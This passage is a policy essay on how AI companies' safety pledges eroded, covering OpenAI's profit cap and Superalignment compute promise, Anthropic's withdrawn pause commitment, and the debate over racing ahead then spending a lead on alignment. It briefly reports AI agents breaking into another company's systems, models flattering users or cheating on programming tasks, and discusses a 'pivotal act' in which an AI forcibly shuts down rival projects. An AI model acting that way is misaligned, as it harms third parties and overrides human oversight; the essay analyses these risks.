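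The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also arranged for its profit cap to grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach 619 times after ten years.

In May 2025 Altman told employees that the profit cap had made sense when it looked as though one project might dominate, but not when there were many strong AI companies. Investors had also made some of their money conditional on a change of structure. That October, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

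The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged this change in court. They used that power to get concessions from OpenAI in return for dropping the profit cap. One was that a safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how much money OpenAI makes for its owners. This example assumes that the caps on all the investors' profits added up to $1 trillion, again an invented figure, and leaves out the right to extra shares. If OpenAI makes $500 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps and now gets $130 billion. If OpenAI makes $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion and now gets $2.6 trillion. The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion, so the Foundation is better off if OpenAI is a very good business but makes less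 than that. The caps were meant for a future in which AI transforms the economy, and in that case the Foundation is now much worse off.

The Foundation can at least spend money now, without waiting for investors to reach their caps. It has said it will commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Its first large round of grants, announced in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, mostly for community work. That is about 0.03% of what its shares were worth, though the Foundation had received them only two months earlier and could hardly have spent much of their value by then.

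### A fifth of the chips

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

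OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it would have later. If, for illustration, the company started with 100 units and its computing power grew fivefold every year, the promised 20 units would be 4% of its 500 units after one year and 0.8% of its 2,500 units after two.

OpenAI also didn't explain how it would spread the 20% over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports several possible readings, described by a person familiar with the team's work. The table shows what three of them would mean at the assumed rate of growth, as a share of all the computing power OpenAI has at the start of each year.

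| How OpenAI provides the 20 units | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 every year | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 5 every year | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1 a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.14% |

If the total only doubles each year, the first row becomes 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, so the promised share still shrinks, though more slowly. Twenty units would still support a lot of research. But experiments on a model that takes 25 times as much computing power to run need about 25 times as much computing power themselves, so a fixed amount allows fewer of them as the models become more dangerous. A promise of 20% of whatever OpenAI had each year would have avoided this problem.

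OpenAI seems not to have provided even the smaller amount. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 stock. The team had only its ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. It did publish research on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

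Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. The sources had reason to hide their names, because departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that rule and was changing it. Leike had also complained publicly, when he resigned in May 2024, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

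OpenAI could have argued that chips other teams used for similar work counted toward the 20%. It had promised the computing power for the problem of controlling superhuman AI, and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But nobody outside the company could have checked such a count, and the team itself had no agreed way to calculate that share.

Most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped coming to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the trouble had begun earlier. Leike left days after Sutskever's departure became official. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into the four-year promise and moved its roughly 25 members to other work.

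Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach based much more on testing the models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. OpenAI had said it would use the chips for something else, though this approach may be a sensible way to do research.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise two months after OpenAI's. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of danger with the precautions it required. Anthropic placed its models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or show early signs of being able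 to copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its "ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still the equivalent of a sixfold increase away from becoming dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the security required for the next safety level wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training it.

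The policy also covered several of the ways a company might get out of such a promise:

- Only the board could change the policy, after consulting the trust that elects most of its members, and Anthropic would publish changes before they took effect.
- Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.
- Dangerous models from other companies wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too. A footnote gave the reason, which was to avoid a "race to the bottom".
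- Anthropic might loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. It would consult governments first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission for the British government's AI safety summit, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic's position on rivals changed first. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without comparable safeguards was creating serious danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how risky AI had become, including its own, and press the American government to act.

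In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar provision to its own safety framework, under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Without that last condition, two companies with such clauses could each cite the other and keep lowering their standards. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met all these conditions.

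Even after the 2024 footnote, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends precautions for the whole industry, but adds that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay highly capable models in two situations:

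- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. The founders of these companies have usually said they were in that kind of race, and leads at the frontier are only a few months long.

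### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism quotes him. He didn't think it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.0 contains the same argument in more detail: if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research.

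Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's board, led the rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year. His account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), covers much more than the point about competitors.

He thought that the evidence about danger would stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic had expected its tests to show when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use that to persuade governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. After more than nine months and a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that if Anthropic paused on evidence like that, people would think it was raising a false alarm.

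Karnofsky also considered the next level of safeguards out of reach. Most people understood it to mean protecting Anthropic's models from theft by state hackers, and the company's leaders thought its models might well need this protection within two years. He saw no way to achieve it in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organization RAND in its announcement of version 3.0, which noted the finding that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

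His most revealing reason concerned Anthropic's own judgment. If the company decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted the pressure gone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, makes the same point, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit how capable its models were.

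This is a good reason to distrust the old arrangement, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up the pause. Anthropic could have let an outside judge, whose own company wasn't at stake, decide when a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky's other two reasons would still stand, because the judge would have faced the same unclear evidence and couldn't have made impossible security possible.

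He also answered people who asked why Anthropic didn't wait until it actually faced a pause. He said the old policy was already distorting the company's work every day, and that dropping the promise at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. Both points are sensible, but a company could avoid ever technically breaking a promise by always withdrawing it before it came due.

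### The people who relied on it

Critics had taken the policy as a way for Anthropic to bind itself against future temptation. Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that", but he thought the impression was wrong. In 2023 he had helped METR develop the idea of such policies. Their main purposes were to speed up companies' work on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause wasn't a core goal, and METR's proposal suggested an exception for a company whose rivals kept going.

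Others remembered it differently. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They had contrasted it with the vaguer promise not to advance the frontier, which Anthropic may or may not have made. Another commenter called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" that people had relied on, including in deciding where to work.

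Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. It is reasonable to ask for those specifics, but they may be hard to get from people who took a job after a private conversation.

The 2023 text gives some support to both sides. Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, so nobody could have been certain that the pledge would last. Karnofsky wrote that there had "always" been language about dropping key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. That fits the 2024 footnote much better than the original text, which made an exception for an emergency involving a rogue state and explicitly ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. A careful reader in 2023 could have expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and security rules,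 but would have found it much harder to foresee that ordinary competition would end the pledge.

One commenter concluded that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi adds that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. A promise about AI may need to last through several changes of management, and the person who has to keep it may always have thought it was a mistake.

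Some critics also pointed out that Karnofsky's family stood to become very rich from Anthropic's shares, a connection he has publicly acknowledged. This is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but the test results are unclear regardless of his financial interest.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 relies mostly on public disclosure. Anthropic must publish a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grade its own progress toward them. It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

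Karnofsky thinks companies get more done with achievable goals, just as a runner goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. The danger is that a company will set goals it would have reached anyway. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects on security and to finish an internal report. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

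Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research in a field like AI and also omits so much that the public can't judge the risk. Since late April the trust has also been able to ask for a review, and it has to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish criticism but can't stop a model. Anthropic was always free to pause whenever it thought it should, and it has now said so explicitly.

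### Why such promises recede

A promise to slow down later is easy to make and brings immediate benefits. It attracts cautious recruits, reassures critics, and may make politicians less eager to regulate. Any sacrifice comes later, if at all. A three-month pause would use up a quarter of a twelve-month lead, but it would leave a company that was two months ahead a month behind. Keeping the promise therefore hurts a company most when the race is close, which is also when rivals are most likely to be cutting corners.

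Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan can be the best option when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a pledge to pause earns a company goodwill worth 5, and there is a 10% chance that it will have to pause and lose 40. The expected loss is only 4, so the company sincerely makes the pledge. If the pause comes due, the company already has most of the goodwill, and it might lose 10 in reputation by breaking the pledge but would lose 40 by keeping it.

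The usual way to secure a promise is to penalize breaking it or to let someone else decide whether it can be changed. A borrower, for example, can't cancel a mortgage because house prices have changed. But OpenAI's managers decided every quarter how many chips the Superalignment team would get, and Anthropic's board could rewrite the pledge that bound the company. The profit cap is a partial exception, because two attorneys general had enough power to demand concessions.

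The closeness of the race doesn't fully explain why the Superalignment team didn't get the chips OpenAI had promised it. If OpenAI's computing power was growing quickly, the promise became easier to keep each year. But product teams could always use more chips, and the safety researchers had lost their strongest advocate. A company can break even a promise that is fairly easy to keep if nobody outside can tell how much computing power it owes.

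Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would now make the world less safe, in which case it shouldn't pause just to be consistent. But then the pledge should never have counted for much in judging whether Anthropic should have entered the race. In the first row of the earlier break-even table, a careful company whose victory carried a 15% risk of catastrophe could justify a speed-up that added five points of risk. If the 15% depends on a pause that the company won't make, and the true figure is 22%, it could justify adding only about 2.7 points.

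Withdrawing the pledge also weakens one of the better hopes from the race models, that rivals will slow down because a careful firm has convincingly committed to going slowly. Anthropic's second condition instead gives competitors a small reason to be careful together, because the company promises to match their care if all of them are careful. This is a reasonable offer, but it lapses if even one company is reckless.

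### A promise that Anthropic kept

Anthropic had promised in 2023 to have stronger safeguards before it released a level 3 model. In May 2025 it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons, so it switched on the level 3 protections, which included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic wasn't sure that the model had reached level 3 and could have used that doubt as a reason to do nothing, but it took the more cautious view even though competition was already intense.

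Keeping this promise was difficult. According to Karnofsky, the programs sometimes blocked harmless requests and annoyed customers, and many departments had to work together to run them. He believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. But the company could do all this by itself without having to let a competitor overtake it, and it later described the costs as "reasonable".

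Anthropic had also made the promise somewhat easier to keep. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level before it reached level 3. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic had explained the insider change at the time, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the bigger danger. That is plausible, but the company reached this conclusion just before the stricter standard would have applied.

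Dropping the pledge to pause didn't end all restraint. Anthropic was holding back its Mythos models from general release at the time, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems.

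## The plan to get ahead and then spend the lead on safety

Anthropic could hold Mythos back in early 2026 because it was ahead. Some people want careful developers to do the same on a much larger scale, at the most dangerous point in AI development. These developers would build as long a lead as they could, then stop making their systems more capable and use the time to make them safe. People in the field call this spending, or burning, the lead.

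Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause and still promises to delay a model in only two situations, one of which is when it has a significant lead. Scott Alexander defended the plan in his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA* as a fallback in case governments can't agree on a global pause. The essay started a long argument among people who mostly agree that AI could kill everyone.

### How the plan works

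One of the clearest outlines comes from an opponent, Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has admired Alexander since he was a teenager. He describes four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies agree on a pause among themselves. By then there may be only one of them.
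3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

People who fear AI may still choose to race because a lead would give them time to work on safety. Suppose two companies are level and would both reach the dangerous point in 24 months. If the careful one works 20% faster, it gets there in 20 months and has four months before its rival does. The rival's dangerous system arrives no sooner than it would have anyway. During those four months, the careful company can study a system very close to the one it has to make safe, and use it to do some of the research.

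The plan works only if the rival doesn't speed up too. If both companies work 20% faster, both arrive after 20 months, neither has a lead, and everybody has lost four months.

The last step is the vaguest. A careless company could still finish a dangerous AI a week after a safe one is released, so the safe AI has to reduce that danger, perhaps by making the world's computers much harder to attack, persuading governments to act, or shutting down other projects by force. In 2014 Alexander hoped that a friendly superintelligence would end the competition permanently, which is an extreme version of the same idea.

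### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His March 2026 post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a pause by both America and China, and the other keeps attacking a pause by America alone. Under the first speaker's proposal, each country would monitor the other's data centers, and they would agree in advance on the conditions for starting and ending the pause. People could keep using existing AI.

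Plan C is his name for everything short of that, including the plan to spend a lead. He contrasts both with SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes Alexander's definition in a long reply. It has three parts, all addressed to those who are convinced that alignment is a serious problem:

- Companies must stop building frontier AI, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
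- Employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to keep racing.

Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that turn out well will have relied on Plan C. Plan A depends on public alarm, well-informed politicians and technology for detecting cheating, while Plan C depends on leading companies that care about alignment. An alignment researcher who quits and gives interviews may make a global pause slightly more likely, but her company will reach the dangerous point with one fewer person arguing that it should stop. Alexander also thinks SURA could make Plan A less likely.

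How much Plan C is worth protecting depends on how well it would work. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and a 95% chance of going well if it does. If Plan C would succeed 60% of the time without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 63.5%, and most of that comes from Plan C. A wave of resignations that raised the chance of a pause to 15% would then be worthwhile only if it lowered Plan C's success rate by less than about two percentage points. But if Plan C would succeed only 10% of the time, the same resignations would be worthwhile even if they cut that rate nearly in half.

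Alexander is relatively optimistic. He puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. He says he reached the second figure by assuming that such a version would cut his overall risk by a little more than half. That assumption is a rough judgement about how much better a well-run race would be, and he didn't derive it from the steps of the plan.

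### What a resignation does

Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that people who are unsure whether a global pause will happen should support one and also prepare for its failure. He also accepts that SURA would wreck Plan C if everybody followed it, since nobody careful would be left to carry out the plan. But people decide individually, and he thinks one more resignation or call to stop could either help or hurt. On balance, he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans. For instance, a well-publicised resignation could frighten the remaining managers into being more careful.

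Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI drew attention to his team's shortage of chips, but OpenAI also lost a senior advocate for safety. His departure isn't a pure case of SURA, because he went on to Anthropic.

Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody should normally stop, and needs a very good reason not to. He allows that the consequences might justify carrying on, but he wants people who do so to admit they are doing something wrong for the sake of a better result. He was appalled that Alexander compared working at a frontier company to paying for its products. A subscriber adds a few hundred dollars a year to a company's revenue, whereas one good researcher can noticeably speed up its next model.

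Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further. In June 2026 she told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety, and said she had called Joe Carlsmith a sellout. Her view is close to the second part of SURA. Mowshowitz says few people hold the full position, and that Alexander is wrong to see a consensus behind it.

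Elmore's rule is simple, and it would deny companies the respectable recruits who make it easier to hire others. But it treats people who train more capable models the same as people who test whether those models lie. Training directly shortens the time available for safety research, while testing does so mostly by making the company look better. Someone could reject Plan C and still want the testers to stay.

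*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, makes a different argument for working on a pause. Far more money goes into making a race turn out well than into stopping it, so an extra dollar or person may do more good working toward a pause, even if a pause is unlikely. Alexander's point about where most good outcomes come from doesn't answer this, because it is about each plan's total effect, not the effect of adding a little more effort.

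A commenter on the same post described a way to combine the two plans. Careful developers would race to build AI that could frighten world leaders in a demonstration, win those leaders' support for a pause, and then use the lead for safety work. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests suggest that a convincing demonstration could take a long time to produce.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

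Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company would announce that it had stopped either its large training runs or all of its capability research, and would move the affected staff to alignment and to improving its products. If others didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

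A pause of this kind does limited harm to the company. If it is two months ahead and stops for six weeks, it will still be about two weeks ahead even if no competitor pauses too. It can keep selling its existing models in the meantime, and the engineers it has moved may improve them. The company can also define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much easier than negotiating one definition with four competitors. It can adjust that definition later to fit what others are willing to do.

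Campaigners have mostly asked companies to promise instead that they will stop if every other company agrees to stop. Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 424* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Demis Hassabis had informally accepted this in principle, and Anthropic had expressed interest without making an explicit commitment. Alexander thought the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. Anthropic made a similar offer in June, which *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, calls "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse.

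Irving doesn't think a company will more readily promise to stop if others do than actually stop first. A company that stops first has only its own training runs to worry about. To keep the promise, managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really paused and what they would do next, and he doesn't think companies tend to act on evidence like that.

But Irving's company would face the same difficulty a few weeks later, when it had to judge whether any competitor had followed. A competitor might cancel one large run but continue hundreds of small experiments, or say it had stopped when it had only finished a model. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company delayed its next training run in late 2026, because they never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. If rivals can't tell a pause from an ordinary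 gap between models, they have little reason to respond to it. Hidden progress also makes it harder for firms to hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's race model.

This is a reason to have outsiders inside each company who can confirm that it has stopped. It isn't a reason to prefer Plan C to Irving's pause, because Alexander's careful companies would also have to verify one another's pause, when AI systems are much more powerful and with perhaps only weeks to do it.

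A conditional pause now leaves a company with less of a lead to use later. Even so, in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while America tried to slow China down.

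The gamble could be worth taking even if it will probably fail. If a six-week pause has a 5% chance of producing an agreement that adds five years (260 weeks), the average gain is 13 weeks, which is more than the six weeks used. The pause breaks even if the chance is about 2.3%. Nobody knows the real chance, but supporters of Plan C would need to believe that it is very low, or that the weeks just before the dangerous point are worth far more than those an agreement would add.

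### If every developer reasoned this way

Buterin objects to Plan C regardless of how long the lead is. He bases his objection on Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, from which he learned to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In one of them, Alexander called logic an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's. Buterin thinks Plan C is a symmetric weapon. A company that wanted to rule the world could follow the same four steps, and so could one that was mistaken about how careful it was.

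Buterin compares Alexander's plan with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants America to dominate. Alexander's tone is much more thoughtful, but Buterin sees little difference between the actions they recommend. Both say that AI is dangerous and that the right people should therefore hurry to build it first.

Buterin has some sympathy for the developers in China and elsewhere who let anyone download their models. American companies accuse some of them of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and call them attackers, an insult Buterin finds hard to take seriously. People in those countries may fear that a few American companies will decide who benefits from AI. If they reason as Alexander does, they should race too, and both sides will think they are protecting the world. Buterin believes the AI scene around San Francisco has shifted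 from seeking large coalitions to trusting small ones, and now sees this kind of racing as normal.

Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he favors bargains that benefit everyone. Alexander's first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second is for the companies that care most about alignment to arrange one among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail.

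This answers part of the charge. If every developer offered to stop whenever the others did, and they could check on one another, they would all stop, so the rule passes Buterin's test. But if each developer also tries to widen its lead until everyone agrees, they all race faster while they negotiate and have more reason to doubt that the others' offers are sincere.

Pace finds Alexander's position distasteful and describes it as supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction. Choosing the lesser evil makes sense in an election, where voting for the better candidate doesn't make the worse one stronger. In the AI race, helping the better company may also lead the worse one to raise more money and take more risks. The comparison to voting therefore works best for people whose support hardly speeds anyone up, such as researchers who only test models, and worst for the engineers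 who train them.

### Anthropic's version of the plan

Anthropic has never published a plan to race ahead, stop, and use its lead for safety work. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers one from the company's behavior. On this reading, Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to do alignment research, and then let its AI rapidly improve itself. It would then gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that permanently removes the danger from other developers.

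CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but first gives the best case for it:

- It is very hard to make humanity safe from extinction in the long run, and this is one of the few plans that goes all the way to the end.
- If there is hardly any risk that AI will turn against people, the strategy might be the best one available.
- People today aren't especially moral, which might justify letting Anthropic gain power.
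- Anthropic's models are better behaved in everyday ways than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success helps a company influence policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The second argument undermines the plan as much as it supports it. If alignment were easy, Anthropic would not need to spend a lead on it and would simply be trying to win. The third is the sort of reasoning that worries Buterin, because nearly every group that wants power thinks it is more moral than most people. It also needs evidence that Anthropic would stay moral once nobody could stop it.

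Better behavior from Anthropic's models is a stronger argument, since it suggests that a win by Anthropic would be safer than a win by OpenAI. But faults in today's models, such as flattering the user or cheating on a programming task, may be poor evidence of how either company's superhuman AI would behave. The break-even calculation represents this difference in safety as the difference between *R* and *r*, and a careful company needs it to hold for the system that wins the race.

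CA23's most practical objection is that Anthropic probably won't have much of a lead to spend. The estimate is less than a month.

### How long the leads are

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, rivals took about a year to clearly beat it. No later model seems to have stayed ahead for that long.

In November 2026 it was hard to say which AI company was ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Ten days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on the research institute Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that Astra was three points behind Fable on a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google said its Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, led Artificial Analysis's ranking of coding agents.

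Chinese developers are further behind, but Amodei's six to twelve months is the most anyone should count on. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In October 2025 it had estimated that open models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because many of the best open models by then were Chinese. Such estimates evidently depend a good deal on which models one compares and how one averages.

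None of these figures directly measures how long a rival would take to catch up, which is what matters for the plan.

Public rankings leave out models that companies haven't released. If one company finishes a model in February, a rival finishes an equal one in June, and both release them in June, the rankings would show a tie even though the first company was four months ahead. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford making the related point that the acceleration METR found in its report on Anthropic is visible only when one includes internal models that are stronger than the public ones.

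Points also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. A rival gaining one point a month would close a three-point gap in three months, but a rival gaining three points a month would close it in one. On tests that the best models have nearly mastered, a large difference in ability can produce a very small difference in score.

A follower may need less time than the leader did, because it knows the approach works and can copy much of it. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, reportedly about a year after it had early results of this kind. DeepSeek released a model of roughly similar ability four months after the preview. A follower could also need more time than the leader if it lacks the chips.

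Finally, a general index may not measure the ability that makes a system dangerous. Two companies' models can have the same average score even if only one of them can run a research project by itself.

The November rankings are thus consistent with CA23's estimate of under a month, but they can't confirm it, because Anthropic or OpenAI might have had a much better model that it hadn't released.

### What remains of a three-month lead

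In a hypothetical example, a company is three months, or 13 weeks, ahead of its nearest rival when it finishes a dangerous model. It needs three weeks of testing to establish that the model is dangerous, one week for the board to decide to stop, and four weeks at the end to test and release the repaired version. That leaves five weeks for alignment research.

Some of this can overlap, since alignment researchers can start work while others are still testing. A company can also decide in advance which result will make it stop. If it cuts the eight weeks to four, it has nine weeks for research. But the three weeks for testing may be far too few, since Anthropic's biology tests went on for months without settling the question.

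Moving people to safety work also takes time. A programmer who has spent years making models faster won't become a useful alignment researcher in five weeks. When Amodei announced in late November that Anthropic was delaying its next training run, dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, but the transfer of more than a hundred other employees was still under way, UA.News reported.

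The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Weeks before a rival catches up | Weeks left for research |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month lead | 13 | 5 |
| Rival works 50% faster by copying methods | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| Rival steals the finished model | 0 | None |
| Rival works twice as fast with AI's help | 6.5 | None |
| Lead of one month | 4.3 | None |
| Two leaders stop, third company six months behind | 26 | 18 |

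Theft is the worst case because it ends the lead immediately, however long it was. It could also leave the careful company worse off than if it had never raced, since a careless rival would have a dangerous model much sooner than if it had built one itself. Racing ahead therefore makes security more urgent, but improving security takes time and so shortens the lead. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to protect the model better against theft, according to Tech Trenches.

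Holding a model back prevents rivals from training on its answers, but they can still train on earlier models' answers. They can also learn from published research and from people who change jobs.

AI that speeds up research makes the calculation less obvious, because it helps both sides. Let *L* be the lead in weeks at today's pace, *s* how many times faster the rival now works, *f* the weeks that the company needs for testing, deciding and releasing, and *a* how many times faster AI makes alignment research. The company can then do

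*a*(*L*/*s* − *f*)

weeks' worth of alignment research at today's pace. With a three-month lead and an *f* of eight weeks, nothing is left once the rival works more than about 1.6 times as fast as today, however large *a* is. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed has a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. At 1.3 times, the company would have two weeks for research, and at two or three times it would have none. METR studied only Anthropic, so its rivals may be slower. The leader's own speed matters only until it stops.

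With a long lead, the same technology can help a great deal. Suppose the lead would be a year at today's pace. If the rival works twice as fast, the company has 26 weeks, or 18 after 8 weeks of fixed overhead. If AI makes its alignment research five times as fast, the company can do 90 weeks of research in those 18 weeks. Without AI speeding up either company, it would have had time for 44.

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers give some reason to hope for a large *a*, at least for faults that people can already measure. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that success would mean developers stringing together temporary fixes long enough for AI to take over the alignment research, and hoping that each generation of AI kept the next one aligned. He thinks this might work, but that the companies' present standard of work makes failure very likely. He also thinks their plans for what to do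 with an aligned superintelligence would be disastrous even if alignment succeeded. Extra weeks would help more with alignment than with those plans.

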